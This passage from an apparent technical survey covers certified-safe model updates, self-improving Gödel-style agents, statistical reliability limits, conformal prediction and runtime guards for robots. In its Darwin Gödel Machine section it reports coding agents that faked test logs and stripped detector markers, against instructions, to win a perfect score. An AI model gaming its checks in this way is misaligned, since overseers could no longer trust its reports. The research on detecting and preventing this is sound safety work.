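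Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turned this idea into a general method. Their first definition concerns the update mechanism, meaning whatever procedure changes the weights. Let θ be the current weights, D′ the new data, and M(θ, D′) the change that the mechanism makes. A function φ scores the network on an example (x, y) from its earlier task, and lower scores are better. The mechanism is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

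E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the earlier task's data. In their experiments φ is one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.05 would mean at least 95% accuracy on the old task after any update. "Every possible D′" includes data that an attacker has chosen. The definition does not require the system to learn anything new, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is safe as long as the starting weights were.

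Their second definition, a locally invariant domain, allows for learning. It is a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one, and every setting in it meets the same limit δ. Once engineers have such a set, they can train with any algorithm and any data, because the guarantee depends only on the final weights. If training ends outside the set, they replace the result with the nearest point inside it, a step called projection.

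A model with a single weight makes this concrete. Let y = w·x, with x between 0 and 2, and require that y is at most 3. The largest output is 2w, so every w up to 1.5 is safe. If the current weight is 1.3 and training on new data proposes 1.8, projection cuts it back to 1.5. (Here the requirement covers every x, which is stricter than the paper's average.)

A second requirement, that y is at least 2.4 at x = 2, needs w to be at least 1.2, so the safe range narrows to between 1.2 and 1.5. The method handles a sequence of tasks in the same way: it computes a domain of safe weights for each task and keeps the weights in the overlap of all the domains. A third requirement, that y is at least 3.2 at x = 2, would need w to be at least 1.6. No weight meets all three requirements, and the paper's procedure stops learning when the overlap is empty.

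The delivery robot could use the same idea for its learned braking rate. Its designers know that the true rate on an ordinary floor is 2 m/s², so they let the data lower the learned value by any amount but never raise it above 2. The dry summer could not have pushed the estimate to 2.5, but it would still have fallen as the brakes wore. This protects people only while 2 is right for the floor the robot is on and the learned value keeps up with any decline in the true rate.

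#### Finding the region in a real network

A real network has thousands or millions of weights, and the exact set of safe settings is too complicated to compute. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for a box that gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. They pass these intervals through the network layer by layer, much as verifiers do with ranges of inputs, to get a worst-case score for the whole box. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once. An optimiser then enlarges the box while a penalty keeps the worst-case score within δ, and a final calculation confirms the result.

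A box leaves out many safe settings. Suppose y = w₂·w₁·x, with positive weights and the same limit of 3, so the product of the weights may be at most 1.5. The box with w₁ up to 1.2 and w₂ up to 1.25 is safe, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The setting w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3 is also safe but lies outside the box. In deep networks the intervals also widen at each layer. The limits on the early layers become so tight that those layers barely change, and most of the learning has to happen near the output.

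The largest box may not be the most useful one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that a long optimisation mostly widened the limits on weights that made little difference, and left the weights needed for the next task almost fixed. So they save several boxes along the way and project onto the one that best suits the new data.

The average in the definition runs over all the data the old task could produce, and engineers only have a sample. The method allows for this with a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1, N held-out examples and a permitted probability β of error, the margin is

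√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

If a 1% chance of error is allowed, the statistical margin is 1.5 percentage points with 10,000 examples and about 15 with 100. The proof therefore covers only the sample, and any claim about the whole task is statistical.

#### What the experiments showed

One set of experiments used handwritten digits. The network learned five pairs of digits one after another, and ordinary training made it forget the earlier pairs. In the hardest version, the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured how well it learned the second pair while a domain protected the first:

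| How they built the domain | Accuracy on the second pair |
|---|---|
| Plain method | 20% |
| Freeze the 5% of weights that matter most to the old task | 39% |
| Use some data from the next task to choose which 82.5% of weights to freeze | 73% |

The results varied a lot between the 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points in the last two rows. The plain method protected the first task but left very little room to learn the second. Data from the next task helped a lot, but a robot cannot collect examples of a situation nobody has foreseen. Without such data, the robot learns the new task less well, but the guarantee is just as strong.

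The computation was quick at this size. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, 13 of them spent computing the domain, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. InterContiNet, an earlier method that also limits weights to intervals, took 70 seconds.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an 18-layer network was trained on the first task, and then only its final part was updated. When the task stayed the same but the pictures changed, this gave better accuracy than established methods for preventing forgetting. The guaranteed minimum, however, was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved without any guarantee. A guarantee has to cover the worst update in the whole domain, so the guaranteed accuracy is usually well below the accuracy seen in practice.

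They also tested the method on text. They took five existing language models, which turn a comment into a list of numbers, and trained one extra layer on each to recognise hate speech in one set of comments. They then updated that layer on five other sets, keeping it inside its domain. The method certified a useful minimum accuracy on the original comments in every case. On the new comments, the updated layers sometimes did slightly worse than freely trained ones would have, and in other cases matched or beat a baseline without guarantees. The language models themselves stayed frozen, so the result covers only the added layer and is no evidence that the method can protect the behaviour of a whole language model during further training.

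#### What an average leaves open

An update can leave average accuracy unchanged while changing which images the network gets wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's camera network must keep 95% accuracy on 10,000 earlier images, of which 200 show a person sitting on the floor. It may get up to 500 images wrong, so an update could misclassify all 200 of those images, improve slightly on the others, and remain inside the certified domain. Engineers can add a separate requirement for people on the floor, but only if they think of it, and every added requirement shrinks the domain.

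The average also covers only the kind of data that the old task produced. If the robot moves to a hospital, the guarantee doesn't cover pictures unlike those from the old building. The ACAS Xu proofs were stronger in this respect because they covered every input within the stated limits. Proving such a property for a whole region of weights would cover every update within the region as well as every input within the limits, but the verifier would have to bound weights and inputs at the same time, which makes the bounds looser still.

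### Systems that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-modifying machine that he called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a program for its ordinary task, a measure of success called utility, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its surroundings. While it works on the task, it also searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected utility than carrying on as it is. If it finds one, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the machine's code, including the part that searches for proofs.

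A machine that rewrites itself has no fixed design, but the process as a whole may still be fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats both the current program and the proof searcher as changeable data inside a larger process. If everything that process can use is fixed and computable, one unchanging program can simulate it, however often it rewrites itself. Rewriting can make the machine better by its own measure, but proving that improvement doesn't prove that the machine can now solve problems that were beyond its resources in principle.

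#### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A machine of this kind has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose that it reasons with a set of axioms and rules T, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It now considers building a successor that also uses T and follows the same policy. To approve it in advance, the machine has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe:

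1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The machine therefore needs a second statement, that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe. It needs this for all the actions the successor might take, including those nobody has thought about yet.
3. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself.
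4. So T can supply the statement in step 2 only for actions that it can already prove safe directly. If T could supply it for every action, T would also prove every action safe, including the harmful ones.

There is no particular reason to doubt the successor, which is exactly as reliable as the machine itself, but the machine cannot prove within T that whatever T proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves.

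One partial solution is to give each successor weaker axioms. A machine that uses T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true" can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can only approve one that uses a theory weaker than T, and so on. If the first machine starts with a hundred such extra axioms, it can have about a hundred generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before.

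Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the loss by leaving the number of remaining steps unspecified in the axioms. Each generation trusts the next for one step fewer than itself, but every generation can use the same rules. They wrote that this only partly addressed the underlying puzzles, and that the right criterion for agents that reason with probabilities remained open. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, does not require certainty. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns, in a precise sense, to trust the probabilities it will assign later. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, so it shows only that such trust is possible in principle.

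In most engineering, the best reply is to avoid step 2. For example, engineers can prove from the code of the delivery robot's new controller that it preserves the stopping invariant at every speed and distance. The controller doesn't produce proofs while it drives, so nobody has to trust its future proofs. Similarly, engineers can keep a fixed proof checker outside the part that changes and use it to check each new version when that version is ready. The reasons for trusting the checker then come from outside the system. The obstacle returns if the system must approve a successor in advance and that successor will make its own decisions by proof, or if the system tries to replace the checker.

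This reply also requires less than Schmidhuber did. His machine needed a proof that a change was beneficial, but a safety argument only needs a proof that the change preserves a stated property. Claude's proofs about the libraries it repaired were proofs of preservation.

#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue for a different reason that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to a realistic AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests should help a coding agent, but whether it does depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that helps in one setting may confuse the agent in another. They therefore test changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof.

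Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Higher scores raise an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark results, proposes one improvement to itself, and edits a copy of its own code accordingly.
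3. The new agent attempts coding tasks from the benchmark, beginning with ten simple checks of whether it can still edit code.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Control versions did worse when they kept using the original agent to make the changes, or always built on the latest version instead of an archive. Some of the gains came from agents whose ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. The improvements, such as better editing tools and ranking several attempted solutions, also helped when the agents used other language models or wrote in other programming languages, which is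 good evidence that they were not specific to one test.

The language model was fixed, and the agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is better at improving itself. This is plausible because the improvements are coding tasks, but the method does not check it, and it would not carry over to an agent that drives a robot. After 80 attempts to raise a score on a limited set of tasks, how much the score proves is a statistical question.

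*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes how some agents cheated. One was supposed to run unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, but instead wrote a fake log of the tests running and passing. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so it later treated its untested changes as tested.

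The developers then tried to use the system to fix this fault. They put markers in the output of the real tools so that a detector could recognise invented output, and asked the system to improve its score on the detector. Many of the resulting changes reduced the faking. But in some cases the agent removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and one such version got a perfect score. The developers caught it because the archive recorded every change.

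A proof would not have prevented this. Removing the markers did raise the score, so a Gödel machine whose utility was that score could have proved the change beneficial and made it. The measure was flawed, as it was for the key-value store that became faster by storing nothing. The agent also had access to what the developers used to judge it. Keeping the markers and the detector where agents cannot edit them would have blocked this trick, but not every way of earning an undeserved score.

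#### Successors in 2026

Later systems still relied on experiments but made more of their own machinery changeable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews several. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to develop further based on its descendants' performance as well as its own score, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so there is no separate stage for testing the new version before it is used. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (February 2026), agents share what they have learned.

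*Hyperagents* (March 2026) went furthest in this direction. The original system told each agent what to improve using a procedure that people had written for coding benchmarks. Agents could not change that procedure, which limited the system in other fields. In the new version, the procedure for making changes can itself be changed, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in several fields.

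Engineers can examine a fixed procedure once and rely on it for as long as the system runs, but they need to recheck an editable one after every edit, and the only check in these systems is a score.

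## What can statistics promise while the system and the world keep changing?

A benchmark score and an accident-free year both come from a limited number of trials. Statistics can turn such a record into an upper bound on how often a system fails, with a stated chance that the bound is wrong. The calculation always assumes that future trials resemble past ones in some way. That assumption can become false when the system learns or its surroundings change, and methods differ in how much resemblance they require.

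### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that n hours pass without a failure is e^(−λn). A high rate would make a long failure-free run unlikely, so the run is evidence against high rates. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

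After 300 hours without a failure, the failure rate is at most about one in 100 hours. Remote Agent was tested for 300 hours, so its tests could not have supported a stronger claim even if nothing had gone wrong, and the claim would have applied only under the testbed's timing.

Designers of aircraft controls aim for about one failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing that rate by testing takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten this enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in 10⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

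Engineers can try to shorten testing by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act, though few autonomous systems are like this. A system that makes one decision a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, while a controller that makes ten decisions a second would need a million years.

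### What 271 million driverless miles support

Cars need less evidence because the human standard is lower. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

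Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but those miles included at least one death. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the human figure also counts deaths regardless of fault. The limits below are calculated from the mileage, and the count of three serious crashes is inferred from Waymo's published percentages.

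| Event | Number | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, if there had been none | 0 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Death, counting that crash | 1 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 3 | 2.9 | 21 |

Only the last row is strong evidence, because serious injuries are common enough to count. Waymo says it has too few miles for a result on deaths alone. The human rates also cover different roads, since 1.09 is a national figure for all roads, while 21 covers ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo drives. An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

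The record is weaker evidence about the cars on the road today, because Waymo's total pools many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far. But if the newest release had driven 10 million miles without a death, that record alone would support an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the same strict view as Fulton and colleagues, that new software means starting the count again.

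### Carrying old evidence across a change

Discarding all earlier test evidence after each update seems wasteful when the change was small. Bayesian methods let an assessor give that evidence partial weight. The assessor begins with a "prior", a distribution that expresses how likely each failure rate seems before testing, and revises it as new evidence comes in. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argued that knowledge of a car's design could reduce the miles it has to drive in testing.

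Few assessors can defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements from them, such as "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below this value". As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then uses whichever prior fits those statements and gives the least favourable conclusion.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer. In their example:

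- the assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios;
- the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones;
- the claim to support is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. These winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is worse than winter.

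The conclusion depends heavily on the 90% belief, which weather statistics support in this example. After retraining a neural network, an assessor has no comparable statistic for "no worse than before". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed in this example and leave the combination of software updates and new conditions to later work. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou also led earlier work on cars that themselves change, but that work assumes the change is an improvement.

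A component that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre can fail by interrupting needlessly or by staying passive in a dangerous situation. A log that only counts "failures" mixes the two. Salako and Muhammad prove bounds with and without this distinction, and find that even cautious use of the coarse log can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Keeping a more detailed log takes work, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

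### Testing each update before accepting it

Testing the update itself avoids the question of how much old evidence carries over. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed this idea in 2015 as high-confidence policy improvement, where a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. Thomas and others later extended it under the name Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who forecasts the behaviour of whole populations. The procedure is short:

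1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a promising update.
3. Use the other to calculate an upper limit on how often the update does harm.
4. Install the update if the limit is low enough. Otherwise report that no acceptable update was found, and keep the old version.

The limit can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the sampling margin for the safe regions of weights. If an update fails in a fraction p of n independent cases, then with probability 1 − δ its true failure rate is at most

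p + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 cases, 1% observed failures and δ = 0.05, this gives 1% + 3.9%, or about 4.9%.

A system that learns every day takes this test repeatedly. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, 100 bad updates produce about five wrong acceptances. The standard remedy is to set an error budget, which is the total probability of wrongly accepting a bad update, and divide it among all the updates to be tested. Dividing 5% equally among 100 updates gives each one δ = 0.0005 and raises the limit to about 7.2%. The limit depends on δ only through a logarithm, so even a million updates would raise it only to about 10.2%.

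Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it applies to any score between 0 and 1. For plain successes and failures, an exact calculation gives about 1.7% for one test and 2.5% for 100. The larger problem is that 100 updates need 100,000 fresh cases, because a system that sees its results on the same 1,000 cases will start to propose updates that happen to suit those cases.

A robot often cannot safely try an update to collect those cases. High-confidence policy improvement instead reweights records from the old policy. Suppose the delivery robot used to choose the left corridor at random on 10% of trips, and the new policy would choose it on 50%. Each recorded left-hand trip then counts five times. The weighted results range up to 5 instead of 1, so the margin is five times as wide, and restoring the original margin takes 25 times as many trips. If the old policy never went left, its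 records contain no evidence about going left.

#### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies an error budget to systems that modify themselves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change was useful, but this version needs only statistical evidence that the new system scores higher than the current one. Before each test, the machine freezes both systems and the scoring rule, and sets aside part of the budget. Both systems then attempt the same new cases.

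A simplified version of the test tracks evidence as winnings in a fair game, starting with a stake of 1. Each case that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, each case that only the old one solves halves it, and ties change nothing. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05 the stake must reach 20, which takes eight wins in a row, and for δ = 0.0005 it must reach 2,000, which takes 19. The system may check the stake after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 1/δ.

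For an unlimited number of updates, the kth test can receive δ/(k(k+1)), because these shares never add up to more than δ. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement then stays below δ, even though each accepted change affects which changes the system proposes next. The proof requires that the system cannot edit the scoring code, the test data or the record of the budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacked this boundary when one of its agents removed the markers.

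Their experiments had mixed results. In one, the system tuned a program for numerical integration in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Accepting whatever looked better on eight trial cases led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical test let through no bad changes and gave a slightly higher final score, 77.7% against 75.8%, but it took about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for every update, with no shared budget, did just as well with fewer evaluations. In simulations with many useless changes, the shared budget cut the percentage of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the improvements it missed outweighed the benefit of preventing them.

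They also trained an image classifier. The first proposed update was right on 3,941 sampled images that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right, so the system accepted it. The next update looked 0.4 points better in development, but the same two counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. Two decisions are too few to test a guarantee about long runs. The revised paper also withdraws the status of several earlier results, including ones on the image set CIFAR-10 and a lunar-landing game, because the published bounds did not support the reported acceptances.

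As each update's share of the error budget shrinks, the tests eventually block useful updates. In the simulations, an update with a real advantage of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, passed a 5% test 28.7% of the time. When tested at the tenth update's share of the budget, the same update passed 4.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of updates the system accepts is finite. A system that runs for years therefore needs larger and larger tests to keep learning.

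Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, offer a weaker guarantee. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted. Each accepted update increases the allowance for error in later tests. They tested TRUST on question-answering and programming agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. When every update that raised the score was accepted, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were harmful. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%, and final scores were higher than with other statistical tests.

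A few bad updates in a hundred may be acceptable for an agent that answers questions, but even one may be too many for a robot among people. TRUST also allows small losses, which can add up. For example, 20 updates that each lose half a percentage point lose ten points in total. TRUST reuses its test cases and corrects for the resulting bias, but its guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, which the user has to judge.

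All these tests assume that their cases represent the conditions the system will meet. A test on last summer's floors doesn't show how the system will handle ice in January, however carefully the engineers divided the budget.

### Keeping the error rate on target as conditions shift

Adaptive conformal prediction does not need that assumption. It builds on conformal prediction, which adds a margin of error to any predictor's output. Suppose the delivery robot predicts its stopping distance and records how wrong each prediction was. If 90% of past errors were below 0.2 m, it predicts that the actual distance will be within 0.2 m of its estimate. As long as new stops come from the same mix as the old ones, about 10% of them will fall outside that range.

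On a new floor the old margin may be too small. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every prediction. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the setting at step t, where a lower setting gives a wider range. Let errₜ be 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

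The guarantee follows from the fact that the setting cannot drift far. Once it is below 0, the range covers every possible value, so the next prediction can't miss and the setting does not fall further. Above 1, the range is empty, every prediction misses, and the setting comes down. It always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The sum of all the adjustments is therefore limited too, and that sum is γ times the difference between the errors the target allows and the errors that occurred. After T steps, the average error differs from α by at most

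(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the initial setting. This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent has chosen.

With α₁ also at 0.1, the bound is 91/T. After 100 steps it is 0.91, which allows every prediction to be wrong. After 10,000 steps it is 0.0091, so the error rate lies between 9.1% and 10.9%. If the robot may instead be wrong only once in a million predictions, the bound takes about 100 million steps to shrink to one in a million, which is more than three years at one prediction a second.

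The guarantee covers the average error rate, not the error rate at any particular moment. Suppose one stop in ten is on a wet floor, and the robot misjudges every wet stop and no dry one. Its error rate is exactly 10%. Nine correct predictions cancel each miss, so the setting never moves for long. The method is working as designed, even though it fails at all the stops that matter. Errors can also come all at once. Suppose 900 correct predictions in a row raise the setting from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes the range as narrow as possible. If the floor then gets wet, 100 misses in a row bring the setting back to 0.1, and the average error rate over the 1,000 stops is again exactly 10%. This case is extreme, but the bound permits it.

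In practice the method often does much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of share prices. The fixed margin failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept close to its target over two-year windows. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the running costs of AI agents, shows that a fixed margin can also be too wide. A margin set on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases when used on long ones, instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected affordable work. The adaptive margin covered 90.0%.

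Later work addresses shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds on coverage over shorter stretches, under conditions on how smoothly the errors vary. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that, in its simulations, existing methods still performed poorly just after a sudden change, while its own method, which also corrects past predictions, adapted faster.

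In practice, the robot must also find out after each prediction whether it was right, which is easy for stopping distances but hard for "nobody is behind that door". It also needs a safe action for when the predicted range covers every value. The delivery robot can stand still, but on a wet floor it may have to do so often.

### Checking a map that the robot learns

A robot can also learn a model of its surroundings and verify its plans against the latest version. The European STRANDS project did this with service robots that worked in a care home and did security patrols in offices. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments totalling 104 days and 116 km. The project judged a deployment largely by how long the robot ran before it needed an expert to rescue it. Even if no failure had occurred in those 104 days, the rule of three would only support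 an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 35 days.

The robots' map was a network of places joined by paths. For each path, they learned from experience how likely they were to get across and how long it took. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), they planned tasks and routes with a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A probabilistic model checker can calculate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal in such a model, and which route achieves it. When the learned numbers change, the robot repeats the calculation, which takes little compute because the map is small.

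For example, suppose a robot can reach the pharmacy through the lobby, where 90% of its attempts have succeeded, or through two quiet corridors in a row, where it has succeeded 97 times out of 100 in each. The model gives the corridor route a 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, chance of success, so the robot takes it. That calculation is correct for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimates from only 100 crossings of each corridor. Hoeffding's inequality, with a 5% error budget split between the two corridors, supports a success rate of only about 83% for each and so about 70% for the route. A planner that always picks the route with the highest estimate also tends to pick routes whose estimates are too high by chance.

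The guarantee also rests on the structure of the model:

- **Independence.** The model treats the second corridor as unaffected by what happened in the first. One crowd could block both.
- **Stability.** A corridor that is clear at night may be full during visiting hours. The STRANDS robots learned daily patterns, which helps with regular changes but not with building work.
- **Completeness.** The survey notes that a planning model leaves things out, and that the rest of the robot's software has to deal with them. A stairwell that is missing from the map has no probability.
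- **Continued experience.** After a few bad crossings, the robot avoids a path and stops learning about it, so an outdated estimate can last for months.

Researchers now want to extend this to agents that learn far richer models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent should learn a model of its world and verify its behaviour against it in the same cycle, while estimating how far the model can be trusted in each region. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

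One technique he builds on, safe policy improvement, keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new behaviour only if it is better under all of them. For the pharmacy route, this means planning with 70% instead of 94%. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and work mainly for small models.

Delgrange also suggests using a language model when the agent meets something new. If a corridor is blocked, the language model would write a revised specification and a small program describing the new situation. A model checker would then test the program against the specification and return any counterexample to the language model for another attempt. This is a research agenda, and he has not built the whole system.

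Its weakest point is the revised specification. A robot that may rewrite "always keep 1 m from people" as "keep 1 m from people where possible" will pass its own check. Someone has to decide which requirements the agent may change, and the model checker has no information about that. The forklift example has a similar limit. The verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified only if the estimate of the model's reliability is accurate for a place the robot has hardly seen.

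## Can a fixed guard keep a learning system safe?

A proof about a neural network no longer applies when the network's weights change, and a statistical test needs new cases for every update. Engineers can avoid both problems by leaving the learning component unverified and putting a guard between it and the machine. The guard checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. If engineers can prove that the machine stays safe whatever the component proposes, the component can keep learning without a new proof.

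### A simple controller in reserve

Simplex, the best-known arrangement of this kind, was developed because working software was hard to change. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager opposed a better process that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Running several copies of the software and following the majority does not help, because the old copies outvote the new ones until most have been upgraded, and then a faulty new version would control the plant.

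A Simplex system has three parts:

- an unverified controller that does the job well and may be new, complicated or still learning;
- a baseline controller that may do the job slowly or not at all, but that engineers have proved safe;
- a switching rule that gives control to the baseline while the baseline can still keep the machine safe.

The rule can also give control back to the unverified controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does this once the system is safe and stable.

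Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorter but not a fast one. They let the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items. They then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast sorter runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast sorter does.

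A physical machine is harder to guard because a program often cannot check whether a steering command is correct. It can still check whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the baseline controller can recover. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states where the secondary one could keep it stable.

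The argument depends on three conditions. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the guard or the baseline; seL4 provides this kind of isolation. The guard and the baseline must both run on time, and the baseline must work despite every fault the engineers assumed could occur.

For the delivery robot, the baseline is full braking and the switching rule is the stopping condition. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s, 1.2 m from an obstacle. The rule requires 1.31 m at that speed, so the guard brakes whatever the policy proposes. After 0.4 s, the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s with 0.56 m left. The rule requires 0.55 m at that speed, so the policy gets control back.

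This rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes the policy will accelerate as hard as possible. A guard could instead test each proposed action. Holding 2 m/s for a tenth of a second uses 0.2 m and leaves exactly the 1 m the robot needs to stop, so the action is safe under the model, though with no room for error.

A third design, often called a safety filter, picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that must stay at or above zero and may shrink only gradually as it approaches zero. For the robot it could be

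h = 2bd − v²,

which is 0.8 in this state. If the filter lets h fall by at most half in each tenth of a second, and the policy proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at about 1 m/s² instead of 2.

### Why the guarantee holds for every policy

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out a general way to calculate such a guard, which they call a shield, for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error, using rewards. The shield comes from a model with a limited number of states:

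1. For every state and action, list every result that the model allows.
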